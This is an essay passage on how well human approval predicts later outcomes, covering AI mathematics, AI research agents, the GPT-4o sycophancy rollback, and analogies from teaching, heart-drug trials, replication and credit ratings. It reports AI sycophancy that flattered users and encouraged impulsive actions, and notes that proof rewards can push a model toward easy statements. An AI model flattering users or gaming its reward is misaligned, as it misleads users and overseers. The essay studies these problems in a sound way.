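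If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, and the model also writes the formal statement, the training rewards choosing statements that are easy to prove. Developers can remove much of that incentive by having people settle on the statement before the model tries to prove it. Those people have to judge the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof. They must also decide whether the result is interesting, which Lean can't check.

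In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and described the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, come with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

A mathematician who reads one of the formalized papers can concentrate on its stated results. If she reads one of the others, she is in much the same position as the readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who had too little time to check the arguments they judged. She knows far more about her subject than they did about theirs and can take weeks, but there are hundreds of manuscripts.

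Researchers could use the unformalized papers to test for drift in mathematicians' judgment. Mathematicians could record whether they believe each proof before anyone formalizes it, and checking in Lean could later confirm some of the proofs or expose gaps in them. Researchers could save these proofs, with their mostly reliable answers, to test mathematicians who read a great deal of AI mathematics. They would need to interpret the results carefully, since correct proofs may be easier to formalize, and a failed attempt doesn't always mean that the argument is wrong.

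### Research without an answer key

Most research has no tool like Lean to settle whether it is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on two unpublished research questions connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

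This is evidence that experts won't approve everything a capable AI system produces, at least when they know the question as well as its original authors do. Few evaluators know a question that well. A reviewer who had never worked on the question might have accepted the same results, but the study's two cases are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

The rejections are also judgments, with no outcome to check them against. The original authors might have been right that the work was poor, or they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Working code doesn't show which, because an experiment can run perfectly while testing the wrong thing. Better evidence might come years later, if other researchers built on one version and found that it held up, but they would probably never try to build on a version that the experts had rejected.

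### The GPT-4o update

Developers get a lot of approval data from chatbots in everyday use, but very little information about what happens afterward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI explained the incident in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

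The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, but it didn't isolate the effect of the added reward, which is therefore a likely but unproven contributor.

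Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

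OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI wrote that the update had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

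OpenAI's accounts don't describe measuring what happened to people who followed the model's advice. Someone who quit her job with its encouragement probably wouldn't have known by Sunday whether that was a mistake. OpenAI therefore seems to have withdrawn it mainly because people disapproved of how the answers looked, not because of an outcome signal in the sense used here. That disapproval was enough to correct the product quickly.

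The disapproval may have differed from the earlier approval partly because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, while people who disapproved were judging many answers together. A user may be glad to hear that her idea is brilliant, but after a few days she may notice that ChatGPT calls all her ideas brilliant. OpenAI wrote in its first post that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

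The episode is also some evidence against rapid drift in human judgment. ChatGPT's users had been reading answers shaped by human approval for more than two years, and enough of them still recognized excessive flattery to make the problem clear within a weekend. But the change was sudden, so they could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. If OpenAI had added the same amount of flattery in small steps over a year, users would have had no such comparison, and their expectations might have shifted with the model. The complaints also gave OpenAI no reason to question the level of agreement users were already used to, which returned when it restored the previous version.

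## Records from teaching, medicine, science and credit ratings

AI products are too new for their slowest consequences to have appeared. But people have been approving professors, drugs, research papers and bonds for much longer, and researchers have compared that approval with later outcomes in all four fields. These cases don't involve AI, but they show how well people judged things before the consequences were known, and what they did once they were known.

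### Popular professors and later courses

Many American universities ask students to rate their professors and use the ratings to decide on promotion and tenure. Students typically give the ratings before they know how well a course has prepared them for later ones. Researchers can't simply compare the ratings with students' later results, because students usually choose their own professors, and stronger students may choose different professors than weaker students do.

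*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided this problem by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigned students to professors in its required courses. The data covered 10,534 students between 2000 and 2007. Every section of introductory calculus used the same syllabus and exams. The professors divided the grading by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise her own students' scores. Students then had to take a second calculus course and several engineering courses, even if they planned to major in the humanities.

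Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved her students' results in calculus and in the later courses. They then ranked the professors on both measures and on one of the rating questions, which asked students how effectively the professor had helped them learn.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and results in calculus | 0.36 |
| Student ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
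| Results in calculus and results in later courses | −0.68 |

The professor who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best student ratings and ranked seventh for results in calculus.

The negative correlations are less certain than they look. The estimates for individual professors were imprecise, and the correlation between the two kinds of results implied by the underlying model is only about −0.15, with an interval that includes zero. Higher scores on each of the six rating questions that Carrell and West report went with worse later results, but three of these relationships were only weakly significant. In a 2008 version of their paper, Carrell and West summarized their findings across all the subjects they studied by describing ratings only as "poor predictors" of later achievement. It is therefore safer to conclude that ratings failed to identify the professors who best prepared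 their students than that students systematically punished good teaching.

The choice of professor also made little difference to any one student's scores. Replacing an average professor with one who was a standard deviation better raised scores by about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in the later courses.

Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus, while students of more experienced professors did better later. Carrell and West could only speculate about why. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught more narrowly to it. Or students who were disappointed by their calculus grades may have worked harder afterward, in which case some of the later results would reflect their own effort rather than deeper teaching.

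Economists later found a similar negative relationship between ratings and subsequent performance at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to classes at random. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) pooled studies that compared sections of the same course and found almost no relationship between ratings and learning. Their result conflicts with the positive correlation between ratings and calculus results at the Air Force Academy, but it gives universities even less reason to use ratings to measure learning.

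The students had little chance to become better judges. A student who struggled in engineering two years later couldn't tell how she would have done with a different calculus professor, and by then other students were filling in the rating forms. Nothing in the study suggests that students' standards were changing. They seem to have made the same mistake throughout, judging teaching partly by how well the current course was going. University administrators had a better chance to learn because they could pool thousands of students' results, but Carrell and West didn't test whether administrators changed how they judged professors.

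### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors often gave them drugs to suppress these beats (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). A doctor could soon see on a recording of the heartbeat whether a drug was suppressing the extra beats, but it was much harder to tell whether it helped patients live longer. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s had been too small to settle that question, according to Wiki Journal Club, a site that summarizes medical studies.

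The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, they looked for patients in whom at least one drug suppressed 80% to 90% of the irregular beats. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. So by the measure doctors had been using, a drug had already worked in every patient who was randomized.

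In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to the final figures in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the early results especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat.

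Doctors had good reason to trust the measure, since patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. But the beats could have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the main cause of death. If so, a drug could suppress them without repairing the heart, and add a danger of its own. Following patients over time can show that a measure predicts a later outcome, but not that improving the measure will improve the outcome. To test that, researchers have to change the measure and wait for the outcome, as this trial did.

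A doctor who relied on her own patients would probably have missed the harm. If she treated 40 patients like those in the trial for ten months, she should expect three or four deaths with the drugs and one or two without them. But even without the drugs, the chance of at least three deaths would be about one in six. She could easily have blamed the patients' hearts, because she knew they were at risk before she treated them and had recordings showing that the treatment had worked.

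The trial changed how doctors judged the drugs. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against giving encainide or flecainide to patients who have few or no symptoms from irregular beats after a heart attack. Healio's *CAST Trial* says the results led to a broader recommendation against this class of drugs for people with coronary artery disease.

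The researchers kept testing the idea behind the treatment with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). This was reasonable, since two drugs can be harmful without every similar drug being harmful. They also kept the placebo group, which mattered more than whether they still believed in the idea. Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, shows that they also stopped the moricizine part early, in August 1991, after excess deaths.

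The broader lesson spread only partly. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration created a faster way to approve drugs for serious illnesses, based on measures considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit, with further trials to confirm it. This can be sensible, because patients with no other treatment may not be able to wait for survival data. But it means doctors still sometimes have to act on measures whose connection with survival is uncertain.

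### Findings that other researchers couldn't repeat

A scientific paper receives approval when reviewers and editors accept it, and again when other researchers cite it. Researchers can later test its findings by replication, which means asking the same question with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reported replications of findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% succeeded by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect on the correlation scale was 0.10 in the replications and 0.25 in the original studies.

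A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was wrong. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the original in some way that mattered. For example, someone repeating a 2009 political experiment that used President Obama has to choose between Obama and the current president. A failed replication is therefore a much less clear outcome than a death in a drug trial.

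Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared replication results with citations for 80 papers in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had averaged 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The difference existed before the failures were published and didn't narrow significantly afterward. Only 12% of later papers that cited a failed finding acknowledged the failure.

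Carol Ting objected to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable by a single significance test. Her objection appears in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead, the relationship with citations was weaker and only marginally significant. The post also criticizes a press release that reported 153 more citations as "153 times more".

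The citation gap may not hold for other sets of papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy included only the psychology papers for which experts had bet on the replication result, fewer than half of those in the original project. *Revised* (2019) analyzed 99 papers from that project and found that those that replicated had almost the same number of citations as those that didn't. Its estimate was imprecise, though, and is consistent with papers that replicated having anywhere from a third fewer citations to about 50% more. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* covered 190 replications from several projects and also found that citations didn't predict whether a finding would replicate. These results make it doubtful that unreliable papers generally receive more citations, but they provide no evidence that reliable papers receive more.

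Researchers also disagree about what a citation gap would mean. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the gap could arise even if reviewers treated every paper alike, because a surprising result is more likely both to be a fluke and to attract attention.

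Whether scientists changed their minds is a separate question, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had little time to observe it. For the *Nature* and *Science* papers, they looked for acknowledgments of the failed replications only in citations from 2019, the year after the replications appeared. Many of the researchers citing these papers may have finished their work before they could have heard about the failures.

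Other studies looked at more papers or longer periods:

- *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by only 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, a change that could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.
- Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared 228 papers with their own earlier citation trends. They estimated an average decline of 14% after a failed replication, and the decline grew over time. Other criticism of the same papers could explain some of it.
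- Ankel-Peters and Fiala, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications published as comments in a leading economics journal between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers rarely cited the comments, which had no effect on citations of the original papers even when they found serious problems.

Citation counts probably understate how much opinion changed, since some later citations are critical. If citations fall by 14% and 12% of the remaining ones mention the failure, citations that don't mention it fall by about 24%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of papers. By this estimate, the papers still receive about three-quarters of the citations they would otherwise have received, with no mention of the failure.

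Retraction reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. *Self-correction in science* found that it cut them to less than half in the following years. A retraction is a formal verdict, and journals usually attach a notice to the paper. A failed replication is reported elsewhere, so a researcher can easily cite the original without seeing it. She may also have seen it and disagreed, because a single failed replication is usually much weaker evidence against a paper than a retraction.

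Scientists seem to be better at recognizing weak findings than their citations suggest. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups predicted replication results correctly 76% and 78% of the time, by each group's best measure. One group made its predictions through structured discussion, and the other through a betting market. About half of the findings replicated, so giving the same answer every time would have been right only about half the time.

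The problem with citations may therefore be more what scientists reward than how well they judge. A reviewer can doubt that a striking result is true and still recommend publishing it, because she thinks others should see it. A person who rates AI answers could likewise prefer an interesting answer that she doesn't fully trust. Showing her that it was wrong wouldn't change her rating much if she already suspected it. The developer would have to ask her a different question, such as how likely the answer is to be right.

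The Center for Open Science notes that many journals in the social and behavioral sciences now have stronger requirements for sharing data and code, and that some check the analysis before publication. The papers in its project are too old to show whether these changes have made findings more reliable. If they have, science will have corrected its standards mainly through new rules, even though individual researchers kept citing many of the old findings.

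### Goods whose quality buyers never learn

The people who bet on replications had a reason to be accurate, because the results would soon show who was right. Many ordinary markets work similarly. A shop that lies about its televisions gets returns and bad reviews, and someone who sells weather forecasts can't hide a poor record for long. In such markets, a seller who cares more about approval than accuracy will probably lose customers.

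*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Michael Darby and Edi Karni, 1973) described a kind of good for which this check is much weaker. Buyers can judge some qualities before a purchase, such as a television's size, and others through use, such as how often it breaks down. The paper called the qualities that buyers can't judge even after normal use, unless they pay for more information, "credence qualities". Economists now call goods with such qualities credence goods.

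In Darby and Karni's example, a patient has her appendix removed. She feels the same afterward whether it was diseased or healthy, so she can't tell from her recovery whether she needed the operation. If the same surgeon makes the diagnosis and charges for the operation, he can profit from unnecessary operations. Choosing among several surgeons helps only if she, or someone who advises her, can find out which ones are honest.

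The soundness of a policy memo, unlike a television's resolution, is often a credence quality, meaning one that buyers can't readily judge even after purchase. Clients may therefore keep buying advice from whoever writes the most convincing memos.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is usually their highest grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities, then combined pieces of these securities into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Investors bought slices of a CDO, and the lowest slices absorbed losses first. The top slice could therefore be fairly safe even if many of the underlying loans weren't.

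Smaller losses can reach a AAA slice if the slice is larger. Suppose a CDO contains $100 million of loans and the agency rates the top $70 million AAA. Losses reach that slice only if they exceed $30 million. If the agency rates the top $80 million AAA instead, losses above $20 million reach it. Banks wanted a large AAA slice because they could sell it at a higher price.

The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings, and could take their business to another agency if they didn't like the result. Evidence from the early 1970s suggests that this arrangement affects ratings. At that time, the agency Moody's already charged bond issuers, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, because its ratings rose.

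Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) with the results of its model. The agency often rated a larger share of a CDO AAA than the model supported. Its adjustments were largest when the model supported only a small AAA share, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs the agency rated AAA met only its default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down.

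Of the four cases, credit ratings come closest to showing that a judge's standard shifted, because the agency's decisions can be compared with its own model. But it isn't clear that anyone's judgment drifted. An analyst who knows that a slice is too large and approves it to keep a client hasn't changed her idea of a safe bond. Another analyst might have seen hundreds of similar deals succeed and sincerely concluded that the model was too strict. The ratings alone don't show which of these happened, but the difference matters for any remedy, because better feedback could help the second analyst while the first needs a different incentive.

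The outcomes were misleading for years. While house prices were rising, a borrower who couldn't afford her payments could often sell the house or refinance, so bad loans produced few losses. The ratings probably helped keep prices rising, since AAA grades attracted investors whose money funded more mortgages. Like the physician who spread typhoid while diagnosing it, the agencies had some influence over the results that seemed to confirm their judgment.

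Once house prices fell, the feedback was severe. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. But a downgrade is another agency judgment rather than a loss. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that AAA-rated securities backed directly by home loans had lost an average of only 2.3% by 2013. CDOs built from the riskier pieces of mortgage securities did much worse. So even after the crisis, estimates of how badly the agencies had misjudged mortgage securities depended on which securities people looked at and whether they counted downgrades or losses.

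Markets did reward a few investors for accuracy. They examined the loans, bet against mortgage securities and made large profits when prices collapsed. But they had to keep paying for those bets while they waited, and their clients could lose patience. Similarly, a rating agency that had insisted on smaller AAA slices in 2004 could have lost business to competitors for years before anyone could see that it was right.

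In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which increased credit rating agencies' legal liability, strengthened government supervision of them and removed many references to ratings from financial regulation. Issuers still usually pay for ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found that after the law, agencies gave lower ratings to corporate bonds and issued more warnings about companies that didn't default. Their downgrades also became less informative to investors. The agencies became stricter, at least with corporate bonds, but not more accurate. A judge who has been punished for errors may start rejecting good work along with bad.

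### How the four cases compare

The table describes the outcomes that people in each field could use to check their approval.

| Approval and outcome | Delay | Coverage | Traceability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student ratings, checked against later courses | One semester to about three years | High at the Air Force Academy, where later courses were compulsory; lower where students can drop a subject | Low for one student; high when a university assigns students at random and pools the results | Fairly high, although students may work harder after a bad grade |
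| Suppressed heartbeats, checked against survival | About ten months on average in the trial | Every patient in the trial; doctors outside it saw only the patients they treated | Low for one doctor; high in the trial | High: a good heartbeat recording can't influence who counts as dead |
| Publication and citations, checked against replication | Seven years in the large psychology project | A small share of papers, nearly all with positive findings | Moderate: a failure may come from the original study, the new one or a difference between them | Fairly high, because the data are new, but researchers must decide what counts as the same test |
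| AAA ratings, checked against losses | Several years, while house prices rose | High in the end, since every security either pays or doesn't | Low: falling house prices hurt good and bad loans alike | Low during the boom, because the ratings helped to support lending |

Whether judges changed their minds depended on more than how long the outcome took to appear. Doctors changed their advice after a trial that followed patients for months, while students at the Air Force Academy could see their later results within a semester but couldn't connect them to a particular professor. In both medicine and teaching, random assignment allowed researchers to trace outcomes to their cause. The trial's results also reached people who could still stop using the drugs, but the students who struggled in later courses had already submitted their ratings.

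### Selection by institutions and by training

These institutions resemble AI training in that people or products that win approval become more common, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* cites a computer model by Smaldino and McElreath in which academic rewards spread poor research methods. The paper adds that even if a misleading measure does little harm in any one hiring decision, the effects could build up over many decisions. Small effects can build up in the same way over the many judgments used in RLHF.

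Training usually applies this pressure much more strongly. A university that kept only the best-rated of 90 calculus professors would be doing something like best-of-n sampling with n = 90. Few would go that far, and universities also consider research, experience and colleagues' opinions. Reinforcement learning can adjust a model over thousands of rounds and produce outputs unlike any the model produced at the start. Professors also have their own ideas about good teaching, which may explain why some kept preparing students well for later courses when ratings gave them no reason to.

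However, weak selection can do serious harm when the measure is wrong. Before the heart trial randomized its patients, doctors chose from only a few drugs, looking for one that suppressed each patient's irregular beats. That is very little optimization by machine learning standards. But suppressing the beats did not protect the patients, and the drugs more than doubled their death rate.

AI developers also have an advantage that these institutions lacked, because they can save a model, give it the same task under different conditions and train another version on a different reward. A university can't rerun a student's first calculus course with a different teacher, and no rating agency could rerun the housing boom with smaller AAA slices. Developers can therefore trace the effects of approval training more precisely than these institutions could trace the effects of their own choices, as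 long as the task has a measurable outcome. They still have to wait for that outcome, even if it takes ten years.
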